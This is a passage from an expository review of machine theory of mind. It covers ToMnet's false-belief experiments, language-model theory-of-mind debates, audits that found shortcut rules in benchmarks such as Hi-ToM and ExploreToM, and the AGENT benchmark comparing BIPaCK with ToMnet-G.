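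At first the researchers found little order in the character summaries of these agents. They then penalised the network for the amount of information in each summary, which pushed it to keep only what helped it predict. After this change, some numbers in each summary encoded the agent's species and others its favourite object. The agents with sight but no memory also unexpectedly split into two clusters. One explored mazes by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule, which are classic ways of following walls without memory.

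ToMnet learned the agents' wall-following habit and used it to predict their behaviour, whereas an inverse planner that assumes efficient agents would treat the habit as noise. But wall-following isn't a goal, a cost or a belief. The network learned it because it improved prediction, and training a network to predict behaviour could produce a mixture of sound psychological principles and quirks of the agents it observed.

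### False beliefs on a grid

To test ToMnet on false belief, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes changed the maze without the agent seeing it. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a one in ten chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. The agent detected the change only if it fell within its field of view. ToMnet always received the whole maze as input, so to predict well it had to distinguish that information from what the agent could have seen.

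The gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test forced an agent to walk past its favourite blue object and on to the subgoal. The researchers then measured how much a swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back towards the blue object's old place:

(P(turn back, no swap) − P(turn back, swap)) / P(turn back, no swap)

When the object's old location was within two squares, the agent could see that the object had gone and was much less likely to go back there. When the location was further away, the swap did not affect the agent's behaviour, and the agent went back for an object that was no longer there. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

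A hand-made scene might have made the network look more capable than it was, so the researchers repeated the comparison in ordinary mazes where the agent had passed its favourite object on the way to the subgoal. ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would change behaviour much more than distant ones, but it still predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on agents that could not have seen them. It also predicted that a mistaken agent would correct its course later. When the agents' fields of view ranged from three to nine squares across, ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it adjusted its predictions to match.

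Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised to get nearly the same curves from a ToMnet trained without swaps. Its training data included agents with a limited view of their surroundings, but none that acted on a false belief after a swap. They conclude that an understanding of belief "can arise simply by observing competent agents".

It is less clear how much the network learned about beliefs. It could have done well by predicting that agents return to where they last saw something and ignore changes more than a few squares away. That is a good part of what tracking a belief involves. But people also form false beliefs because someone lied to them or a box has the wrong label, and distance doesn't help predict those beliefs.

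ToMnet in this form also can't report a belief. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, and then trained ToMnet to predict these statements from behaviour alone. ToMnet learned that agents with poor sight more often report false beliefs. This worked because the agents' statements were available as the right answers during training. Rabinowitz and colleagues say the method probably won't scale in this form, since people have far less access to each other's beliefs and nobody could predict another person's beliefs about everything.

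### Why prediction might lead to principles

The general argument starts from the fact that agents' actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how much effort each action takes. A network that represents these causes should therefore predict actions better than one that doesn't. It could instead memorize what each agent does in each maze, but it would have to store more with every new agent and maze, while the rule that agents take low-effort routes to what they want stays the same length. With enough variety, the rule becomes the most compact way to predict well. If training favours compact solutions, the network will learn the rule without having it built in.

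*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether representing desires and beliefs helps a network predict behaviour. It uses simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. Each has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that a few of the places are closed. The table shows how often different observers picked the right destination after seeing three quarters of the path. The pedestrians in this test did not appear in training, and their combinations of false beliefs were new. Guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

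| Observer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Network that sees only the current path | 41.0% |
| Network that also sees the agent's past trips | 37.6% |
| The same, with desires and beliefs as extra training targets | 40.9% |
| Network in which past trips count only through inferred desires and beliefs | 52.3% |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 58.3% |

Information about pedestrians' past trips did not improve the predictions of a network that learned from behaviour alone. It did help when the designers forced the network to infer desires and beliefs from those trips before making a prediction. When Doering and colleagues removed the desire component, accuracy on their standard tests dropped substantially, but removing only the belief component changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. In this world, a network trained to predict behaviour benefits greatly from representing desires and almost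 not at all from representing beliefs, presumably because false beliefs seldom change where a pedestrian goes.

The experiment used only 15 training agents, far too few to show the effect of training on more varied agents, and the planner benefited from a model of movement close to the simulator's. Still, it shows that the argument depends on the training world, because a network will learn about false beliefs only if agents often act on them in ways that a simpler explanation could not predict.

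### How far the test agents were from the training agents

ToMnet's test agents were new individuals, but they came from the same species as the training agents, sought the same types of object and lived in mazes from the same generator. The 120 test agents in the three-species experiment were networks trained from different random starting points, each in four versions with different favourite objects. ToMnet's success with them shows that it can model new agents of a familiar kind, but a principle should also hold for unfamiliar kinds.

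With the random agents, a ToMnet trained on one species predicted others less well because the expectations it had learned no longer fitted. Any observer with the wrong prior would also predict less well, so this isn't a flaw in the network. It means that ToMnet's general knowledge was a description of the agents in its training set. Whether that description amounts to a principle depends on how varied those agents were. Shu and colleagues later adapted the design as ToMnet-G to test this kind of transfer on their AGENT scenes.

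Variety in the observed behaviour also does not guarantee that the simplest rule to learn is about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that a language model handles false beliefs with the same mechanisms it uses for out-of-date photographs. A network that learns a general way to detect when a representation no longer matches the world has learned something abstract, but it may answer false-belief questions correctly without any assumption specific to agents.

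### What still has to be supplied

The amount of data ToMnet needed is a problem for using it to explain how infants learn. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculation by Julian Jara-Ettinger, who helped develop the naïve utility calculus. ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. To learn the same way, an infant would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day, or about four a second if it were awake for 12 hours. For most of ToMnet's training, the label was the agent's next action, which an infant can also see, but the number of demonstrations is still implausible for a child. Machines can be trained on this much data, so the calculation doesn't settle whether they can learn the principles.

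Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, accepts that observation is essential but doubts that a single round of training is enough. He argues that people build up their understanding of others over years of varied contact, and that a machine should likewise keep updating its models. He proposes that the machine start by using its own reasoning to simulate any agent it has not encountered before.

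*MetaMind* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of agents in a combat game. Each agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own behaviour, then extends the skill to unfamiliar agents by analogy. The paper reports a win rate 54 per cent higher than that of earlier decentralized systems that model several agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a network derived from ToMnet to help an agent adapt to new partners, for example in the cooking game Overcooked. The network learns from labels for a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Both systems have a built-in assumption that behaviour comes from goals or intentions, so they only have to learn how particular mental states show up in behaviour. The claim that a network can learn this is more modest than the one Rabinowitz and colleagues made.

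### From watching agents to reading about them

Language models revive the full claim on a much larger scale. They train by predicting the next piece of text, and much of that text describes what people do and why. The text also contains something close to the labels that ToMnet lacked, because writers often state what a character wants or wrongly believes.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a clear, current statement of the argument in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. They first argue that a model needs a method for multiplying to continue the worked solution of 347 × 28. Hu and colleagues also used multiplication as an example. Marks and colleagues then give a story that one of Anthropic's models wrote before any assistant training. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and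 he writes a lukewarm reference. They say that continuing the story this way requires a model of what both characters believe, intend and desire. They compare a language model to an author who has to understand the characters' psychology.

Proponents also cite internal features of such models that become active when people in a text are secretive or sarcastic. Switching these features on makes an AI assistant behave the same way, which suggests that models learn character traits in a form that applies to more than one character. It is weaker evidence that they have learned how beliefs, costs and desires combine to produce an action.

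The comparison with multiplication is also weaker than it looks. A multiplication problem has one right answer, which a model without a method will usually miss, but a story has many acceptable continuations. Because rivalry over a promotion is a familiar plot, a model could produce one good continuation either by grasping David's motives or by drawing on the many stories about people like him.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, defends a broader version of the view. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he suggested that learning complex sequences, together with social interaction, may be enough for theory of mind. In an excerpt from his 2025 book, published by Closer to Truth, he goes further and treats prediction and intelligence as the same thing. In the book's chapter *Other Minds*, published by Antikythera, he explains why social life should favour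 predicting other minds. A predator and its prey each gain by anticipating the other, and so by anticipating the other's anticipations. He argues that neural networks can in principle learn this, since they can approximate any function. That establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. He accepts that such abilities depend on the setting, and says they would not emerge in a system like AlphaGo, which assesses each board position afresh and never models its opponent's psychology.

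Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, offer a more cautious defence. They reason that a model under pressure to compress what it learns might use the same mechanisms to work out what people believe and what speakers mean. In 20 language models, they switched off small sets of units that responded strongly to stories about mental states. This reduced accuracy on both kinds of task more than switching off the units that had responded least. They call the evidence suggestive. The same units also seemed to matter for tracking objects, so the shared mechanisms may not be specifically social.

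*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model reasons the same way in two small worlds with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a box of fruit nearby and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in 90. The researchers varied what he liked, what he believed and what was actually on offer, and asked GPT-4o to predict his choice in every combination.

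In each world, the predictions agreed best with a model that combines costs, desires and beliefs as people do. Yet GPT-4o's predictions for the fruit had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions for the corresponding films. When it worked backwards from a choice, the correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs but only 0.18 for its inferences about desires. This pattern would be expected from a model that has learned how people behave in many particular situations without learning one rule that covers them all.

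The version of GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024, and later models may well be more consistent. Perfect agreement is also too much to expect, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a greater burden than walking 50 steps, and a sensible observer might weigh the two differently. That could explain some of the mismatch in the predicted choices, but it less easily explains the correlation of 0.18 for what the character likes.

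## The view that learned models succeed by shortcuts

A third group of researchers accept that learned models often give the right answers, but suspect that many of those answers come from shortcuts. GPT-4o's uneven answers about fruit and films would not surprise them. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) makes this case about neural networks that learn by watching other agents or playing with them. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) makes a similar case about language models.

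### Why a right answer may show little

The sceptics' first premise is that a machine can pass the usual tests of theory of mind by using surface regularities. An engineer can teach a network Go by training it on Go, but no task exercises only theory of mind. Researchers therefore pick a task that people seem to solve by working out what someone else sees or believes, but a network may solve it some other way.

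The second premise is that training rewards correct answers however the network reaches them. A rule about distances that gives the right answer earns the same score as an inference about beliefs. Image-recognition networks, for example, have learned to classify objects by the image background. Aru and colleagues expect similar shortcuts in theory-of-mind tasks, where training does not specifically require a network to infer hidden mental states.

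If both premises hold, passing a test is weak evidence that a network has learned a principle, because one that had learned only a shortcut would also pass. This doesn't show that any particular network uses a shortcut. Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for five kinds of task but say they are not claiming that the networks used them.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, add that in ordinary life people first have to notice that a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind. A test question that asks what Anne thinks Sally thinks removes this step. When they asked GPT-4o how many levels of belief each question in two benchmarks involved, its answers were nearly perfect. They argue that the rest of the task is a logic problem.

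Ullman argues that failures should count for more than passes. In his version of the multiplication example, a machine gets 100 easy problems right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores over 99 per cent, but it has probably only memorized answers.

The strength of this reasoning depends mainly on whether a question separates the two explanations, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a model that has learned the principle gets 95 per cent of all questions right. A model with a shortcut does equally well on ordinary questions, but gets only 5 per cent right when the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Passing a hundred ordinary questions would not change the odds between the two explanations. One failure on a question where the shortcut points to the wrong answer would shift the odds by 19 to 1 towards the shortcut (0.95 / 0.05), and one pass would shift them just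 as far towards the principle. A failure would be weaker evidence if a model that had learned the principle often made mistakes. If it got 30 per cent of these questions wrong, one failure would favour the shortcut by only about 3 to 1.

Ullman was replying to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests we give to children. Ullman found that the model failed when he altered the stories slightly, but he thought later models might well pass. Even then, he argues, the tests could be valid for children and not for machines, because people judge a mind partly by what they know of how it works. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recording that does. Aru and colleagues similarly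 argue that children don't acquire theory of mind by practising the Sally-Anne task, so when they pass it they are using something they learned elsewhere. A network trained on thousands of such stories may have learned only the patterns in them.

Taken too far, this reasoning would let a sceptic dismiss any result. Ullman does think a machine could have theory of mind, and he recommends combining language models with explicit models like those of Baker and colleagues. Aru and colleagues propose checking for shortcuts by finding and removing the part of a network that seems to represent another agent's mental state. If the network still does the task, it was probably using a shortcut, or at least did not need that part.

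Ullman says he did not publish a large set of altered stories as a benchmark because developers could train the next model on it. The model would then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. In a footnote, he apologizes that his own paper may have the same effect.

### Cues in scenes, words and the order of events

*Mind the Gap* takes its main example from experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees behaved as if they could tell which food a dominant chimpanzee could see. Three of the paper's four authors had earlier trained an artificial agent on a version of this task, and it learned to take the food only when the dominant agent was not observing it. The paper points out that the trained agent could have done this from the dominant one's position and orientation relative to the food, without representing what the dominant one saw. It suggests that ToMnet could have predicted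 false beliefs in a similar way, from positions and distances.

This example is somewhat ambiguous. On an open grid, position and orientation determine what an agent with a fixed field of view can see, so a rule based on them will often lead to the same choices as taking the agent's perspective. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a scene in which they predict different choices, such as one with a wall between the dominant agent and the food.

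Single words can also act as cues. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 language models short stories in which someone moves an object while another character, John, is either present or away. Each story ended with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers measured which location the model favoured. John's knowledge does not depend on the ending, but on average the models favoured the original location more strongly when the ending contained "thinks". Writers often use the word for claims that are doubtful or false, so a model could learn to associate it with mistakes.

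A model can also learn the usual order of events in a story. If it has learned how the Sally-Anne story goes, it can name the object's first location without keeping track of who saw what. GPT-3.5 showed signs of this when Ullman asked where a man thought a cat was after he had moved it himself. The model answered with near certainty that he thought the cat was in its old place.

Test designers have known about such regularities for years. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) recounts that Le and colleagues introduced a set of stories called ToMi in 2019, after exposing patterns that models could exploit in earlier tests, but ToMi also failed an audit seven years later.

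### An audit of eight benchmarks

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) began the audit in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* after a puzzling result. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to four levels deep, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the beans are. The model got more than 95 per cent of the three- and four-level questions right but only 89.5 per cent of the easier ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. The researchers looked through the questions and found that they could answer almost all of them by saying where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room.

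They then devised a way to look for such rules in other benchmarks. A language model reads a small sample of questions with their answers and proposes rules that might predict the answers. The researchers turn each rule into a short program and run it on a separate set of questions. They count a rule as a shortcut if it beats both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points.

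A second check measures how much simple features, such as the length of an answer option, reveal about which option is correct. The score for each feature is

I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct, and I(Z; Y) is the amount by which knowing the feature Z reduces it. A useless feature scores 0 and a perfect giveaway scores 1. Zhong and colleagues flag a benchmark if the average over all the features is 0.15 or more. With two equally likely answers, a feature that picked the right one about 72 per cent of the time would score 0.15. Because the check uses an average, it could miss one strong giveaway among several useless features.

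Four of the eight benchmarks failed the audit. The table gives the main rules for each.

| Benchmark | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned, or the first if the question is about the beginning | 91% |
| FANToM | Answer yes if the person's name appears in the shortened conversation; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions the rules cover |
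| ToMi | Name the last container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first if it asks about the beginning | 75% |

On these benchmarks, the rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o did without any training on the tests.

The Hi-ToM result is the most damaging, because the rule leaves out three of the four people in a four-level question and still gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The same rule is close to correct reasoning when the question is about one person's belief, however, because people usually think an object is where they last saw it.

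The case against ToMi is much weaker. A question about where an apple "really" is does not concern anyone's belief, so naming the last container is a proper answer. Questions about the beginning of the story do not concern belief either. To show that ToMi has a shortcut, an audit would need to report how accurately simple rules answer its belief questions alone.

The other four benchmarks, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed the audit. Zhong and colleagues think that questions about what people want or intend are harder to answer by a shortcut than questions about where someone thinks an object is, because keeping track of events is not enough. But such an audit can't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80 per cent of the simple ones.

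The audit also suggests another explanation for some earlier results. ExploreToM contains stories selected because models found them difficult, and GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training on data of this kind raised accuracy by about 27 points, and takes this as evidence that models can do the task with the right training data. But a few rules of thumb reach 91 per cent on ExploreToM, so the models may have learned only those rules. Training on thousands of similar stories can make even very hard ones easy for a model.

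### What models learn from training on these tests

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, had trained a small language model on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM about a year before the audit. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion adjustable parameters. They took 900 training questions from each benchmark and trained seven versions of the model, one for every combination of the three benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each version wrote out its reasoning and then its answer, and received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format.

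Each version improved greatly on the kinds of question it had trained on. On FANToM's false-belief questions, for example, accuracy rose from 27 to 91.5 per cent. On OpenToM, which none of them had trained on, the seven versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, while the untrained model scored 59.2 per cent when told to reason step by step.

The skill didn't even carry over to a different type of question about the same kind of conversation. The version trained only on FANToM had learned to classify false beliefs, but when asked to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0.

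The results on Hi-ToM were stranger. A version trained on questions of one to three levels scored 73.3, 77.5 and 86.7 per cent on them, and 94.2 per cent on unseen four-level questions. A version trained only on four-level questions fell from 65.8 to 35.0 per cent on one-level questions. Someone who understood nested beliefs would not find four levels easier than one. The rule that Zhong and colleagues later found would explain much of this pattern, because it works best on questions with the most levels.

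Zhong and colleagues trained the same base model on the benchmarks that had passed their audit and did not remove the shortcuts from the other four. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which here trains the model to give the correct answer without written reasoning. On OpenToM, with 2,800 training questions, accuracy rose from 46.4 per cent to 83.1 per cent with fine-tuning and to 89.1 per cent with reinforcement learning. AutoToM, which builds its own Bayesian model of a story, reached 56.9 per cent using the same base model without training.

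They also tested transfer in several ways. In one test, the model trained by reinforcement learning on only one-level OpenToM questions scored 95 per cent on those and 74.3 per cent on two-level questions. Here the model did worse on the harder questions, as one would expect if it was reasoning about beliefs. The fine-tuned model scored 65.3 per cent on the two-level questions, and the untrained model scored 45.7 per cent.

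Another test used MMToM, which combines video with text. The researchers trained two versions of the model on scenes in an apartment, one by reinforcement learning and the other by fine-tuning, then tested both in five new settings, including ancient Egypt and a medieval castle. In the new settings, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 80.9 per cent for the reinforcement-learning version and from 74.3 to 67.0 per cent for the fine-tuned version. The reinforcement-learning version also lost less accuracy when the researchers changed a few words so that the right answer flipped.

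The two studies agree where their experiments overlap, although their conclusions seem opposed. The table shows how the seven-billion-parameter model performed when each group trained it by reinforcement learning on one set of benchmarks and tested it on another.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.4% |
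| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Both groups found that training on ExploreToM made the model worse at Hi-ToM. They used the same base model, so model size can't explain why their overall results differ. They used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and different numbers of questions, but Zhong and colleagues' method also transferred badly when they trained on ExploreToM. The training data is therefore the most likely explanation, since all three benchmarks that Sarangi and Salam trained on later failed the audit.

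But better data did not produce a general ability. Training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO by only 2.9 points, whereas training on ToMATO itself raised it by 22.5. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because simple rules work so well on that benchmark. The drop on Hi-ToM is also hard to interpret, since a model that has learned one benchmark's shortcuts may do badly on another where different shortcuts work. The two studies support the view that a small model learns whatever helps it answer its training questions, and that training on questions without obvious shortcuts leads to somewhat broader skills. Neither study tested the much larger models now in use.

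Shortcuts may also explain why studies disagree about whether written reasoning helps, since a model gains little from reasoning when a simple rule gives the answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning without written reasoning often matched or beat reinforcement learning. They concluded that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states. Zhong and colleagues also found fine-tuning slightly ahead on ExploreToM (95.8 against 94.3 per cent), but they found reinforcement learning ahead on the benchmarks that passed their audit.

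The most recent of these studies, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives with what they will do. This worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or free-form reasoning across four benchmarks. Rules from the models with at least three billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers.

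Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read them and judge whether they are about perception and belief. But the audit's rules are also if-then rules, and a rule can help a second model without being a principle. For example, telling GPT-4o-mini to name the last container mentioned would probably raise its score on ExploreToM.

### People use cues too

People use shortcuts too, so the objection to machines may also apply to people. Aru and colleagues accept that adults fall back on general knowledge and rules of thumb when another task occupies their attention. Some psychologists distinguish a fast, inflexible system for tracking what others see and believe from a slower, more flexible one that develops later. Infants tell agents from objects partly by simple cues such as eyes, movement that starts from rest and the way living things move. A more radical proposal is that intuitive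 psychology consists only of such cues. If so, a network that relied on the right cues would understand agents much as people do.

There is some evidence that adults also use the word "thinks" as a cue. Trott and colleagues compared their models with 613 people who had completed the same stories, and found that people also favoured the old location more when the sentence contained "thinks". The effect was about as large as in a typical model. But people's answers depended much more than any model's on whether the character had been present when the object moved. People seem to use the cue and also keep track of what the character knows. All 41 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the sample excluded the strongest commercial models of the time.

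The usual objection to an account based only on cues is that the number of cues grows too quickly. Suppose one character is heading for a box and another steps in the way. An observer could rely on the cue that anyone who blocks someone else is unkind. But if the first character is a known bully, blocking him may be a good deed. If the box contains something dangerous, the second character is protecting him if he doesn't know about the danger, but being paternalistic if he knows and wants what's inside anyway.

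The scene has eight versions, depending on whether he is a bully, whether the box is dangerous and whether he knows what is in it. A fourth yes-or-no fact would make sixteen. An observer with a list of cues might need a separate entry for each version, while one who reasons from goals and beliefs needs only one more variable for each new fact. The motion-cue model in the food-truck studies had a small version of this problem, since it needed a new set of weights for the second experiment.

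The count probably overstates the difficulty, because many facts make no difference to the judgement and a network can use the same cue in many scenes. Reasoning about every combination of beliefs and desires also takes a lot of computation, so a sensible observer might use cues in familiar scenes and reason about beliefs and desires only in unusual ones. The argument is strongest against a model that has only cues, which should do well on familiar scenes and start to fail when known elements appear in new combinations.

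Aru and colleagues recommend training in open-ended environments such as XLand, where many agents cooperate and compete on a wide range of tasks, over training on any single test. They agree with Rabinowitz and colleagues that varied experience matters, but doubt that it would be enough. Newborns prefer to look at faces, which directs their learning towards other people, and networks may need a similar bias. Language may be necessary too. Deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently develop theory of mind much later than other children, and Aru and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone comes to understand false beliefs without language.

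## Whether learned expectations carry over to new physical situations

Researchers have to change the scene to find out whether a network has learned a principle or a shortcut. Suppose an agent has been jumping over a wall to reach a cone. An observer who assumes that agents avoid needless effort will expect it to use a door if the wall has one, and to go straight to the cone if the wall is gone, but an observer who has learned only that this agent jumps will wrongly expect a jump in both cases.

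AGENT (Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint, uTility), a set of tests by Shu and colleagues, makes changes of this kind to scenes taken from infant experiments. It also tests models on kinds of change that were missing from their training.

### Thirteen types of trial

A program generates the animations in the 3D simulator ThreeDWorld. They show an agent, one or two objects it might want and, in most cases, an obstacle such as a wall, ramp, platform or chasm. Each trial starts with one or more familiarization videos, followed by either an expected or a surprising test video of the same agent. Only in the expected version does the agent's behaviour make sense given what it did before and what is now in its way.

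Each of the four scenarios is based on one of the infant studies. In the first, the agent chooses between two objects, and the observer should expect it to choose the same one again. In the second, the obstacles change, and the observer should expect the agent to take an efficient path. In the third, the agent takes a roundabout path that is partly hidden by a screen, and when the screen falls, the observer should expect to see something that explains the detour. In the fourth, the agent shows how much effort it will make for each of two objects, and the observer should expect it to choose the one it worked harder for.

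Each scenario has between two and five types of trial.

| Scenario | Type | What is particular about it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 1.1 | Both objects are equally hard to reach throughout |
| | 1.2 | Equally hard in familiarization; the preferred object is easier at test |
| | 1.3 | The preferred object is harder in familiarization; equally hard at test |
| | 1.4 | The preferred object is harder in familiarization and easier at test |
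| Action efficiency | 2.1 | The obstacle has gone |
| | 2.2 | The obstacle is out of the agent's way |
| | 2.3 | The obstacle is smaller |
| | 2.4 | The obstacle is of a different kind |
| | 2.5 | The old path would now go through something solid |
| Unobserved constraints | 3.1 | In the surprising video, the screen hid no barrier |
| | 3.2 | In the surprising video, it hid a barrier, but the agent's path was still inefficient |
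| Cost-reward trade-offs | 4.1 | Both objects are equally hard to reach at test |
| | 4.2 | The preferred object is easier to reach at test |

Most of the variety is meant to keep networks from passing by using simple cues. If the obstacle always disappeared in the efficiency trials, a network could pass by learning that agents jump when there is an obstacle and go straight when there isn't. This rule fails in type 2.2, where the obstacle is still in the scene but no longer matters. A network might then learn to expect whichever path is closest to a straight line, which works until type 2.5, where the straight line runs through something solid.

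The scenario with the screen needs a control too. If the surprising video always revealed an empty floor, a model could identify it by the empty floor without using the agent's path. In type 3.2, both versions reveal a barrier, so the model has to determine whether that barrier explains what the agent did.

### How AGENT scores surprise

Shu and colleagues divided 3,360 trials into 1,920 for training, 480 for tuning the models and 960 for testing. The training trials contain only expected videos, so a model has to learn how agents normally behave and then detect when one behaves otherwise, roughly as an infant must.

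For each test video, the model gives a number for how surprising it is. These numbers mean little by themselves, since one model may use a wider range than another, so the score depends only on their order. If a set of trials with the same familiarization has N₊ surprising videos with ratings r₊ and N₋ expected videos with ratings r₋, then

accuracy = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σ 1(r₊ > r₋)

The sum runs over every pairing of a surprising video with an expected one, and 1(r₊ > r₋) is 1 when the surprising video has the higher rating and 0 otherwise. If a model rates two expected videos 20 and 35, and two surprising ones 30 and 60, three of the four pairings are in the right order, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

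This scoring method makes people and models easy to compare, but it discards information. A model that rates the surprising video 50.1 and the expected one 50 gets a full score. The score also doesn't show what in the video raised the rating.

### The two models

The first model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), is an inverse planner. Psychologists use "core knowledge" for the basic assumptions about objects and agents that infants may start with. BIPaCK has a physics engine, software that calculates how things move and collide, and a planner that looks for the best way to reach a goal in that simulated world.

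BIPaCK begins by setting up its own rough copy of the scene. It then proposes some values for the physics and for the agent, including how rewarding each object is and how much the agent minds effort. With these values, the planner works out the path of greatest utility, and the physics engine makes sure that the agent could move that way. BIPaCK compares the simulated path with the one in the familiarization video and repeats the process with other values. In outline, writing Θ for the agent's rewards and costs,

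P(Θ | familiarization) ∝ P(Θ) × exp(−β × D)

where D is the distance between the simulated path and the real one, and β sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a proposal. If the agent climbed a ramp to a cone and ignored a ball beside it, simulations in which the ball is worth more will end up in the wrong place, and their probability will be close to zero.

At test, BIPaCK uses the rewards and costs it inferred to plan again in the new scene. It measures surprise as the expected distance between the paths it plans and the path the agent takes. It does not need to have seen a similar obstacle before, as long as the physics engine can simulate the new one.

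The second model, ToMnet-G, adapts the original ToMnet to three-dimensional scenes. It represents each scene as a graph (the G in its name), with one node for each thing in the scene, and learns how the nodes relate to one another. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each familiarization video into a list of numbers. ToMnet-G pools these lists into the character summary e_char and produces a second summary, e_mental, from the start of the test video.

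A final network takes both summaries and predicts how far the agent will move next, Δx. The program adds this to the agent's position,

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + Δx

then updates the scene and predicts the following step, until it has a complete path. As with BIPaCK, surprise is the distance between the predicted path and the real one. But ToMnet-G has no planner and no physics engine. If it is to expect an agent to go round a wall, it has to learn from the training videos that agents don't pass through walls.

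In the main results, both models received the true positions and shapes from the simulator, so neither had to recognize anything in a picture. Their scores therefore reflect only their reasoning about agents.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar trials

Shu and colleagues first trained the models on all 13 types and tested them on new examples of the same types. Then they held out one type at a time, training on the other 12 and testing on the missing one. In a third test they held out a whole scenario and trained on the remaining three.

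| Training | People | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Tested type held out | – | 65% | 94% |
| Tested scenario held out | – | 71% | 94% |

ToMnet-G, a learned model, matched people when it had trained on the same types of trial it was tested on (first row). When it had not (second row), its score fell by 25 percentage points, more than half the distance to chance, whereas BIPaCK's fell by two.

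People have only one score because they had no training set. Their expectations came from everyday life, and every type of trial was more or less new to them. The fairest comparison for their 91 per cent is therefore the network's 65 per cent, not its 90.

ToMnet-G did worse with a single type missing than with a whole scenario missing, which is odd because it had less relevant training in the second case. One possible explanation is that training on the other types in a scenario can mislead the network. In four of the five efficiency types, an obstacle shrinks, moves, changes or disappears, so a network trained on those four may learn to predict straighter paths than before. That prediction is wrong for the fifth type, but a network trained without the efficiency scenario wouldn't have learned to make it.

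Shu and colleagues also trained the models on a single type or a single scenario and tested them on all the others. ToMnet-G did no better than chance on some combinations. BIPaCK also failed on a few, so building in a planner does not guarantee success.

### A preference for easy objects

ToMnet-G's errors suggest what it had learned. These are its scores on the goal-preference trials.

| Cost of reaching the objects at test | Equal cost in familiarization | Preferred object harder in familiarization |
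|---|---|---|
| Equal | 57% | 67% |
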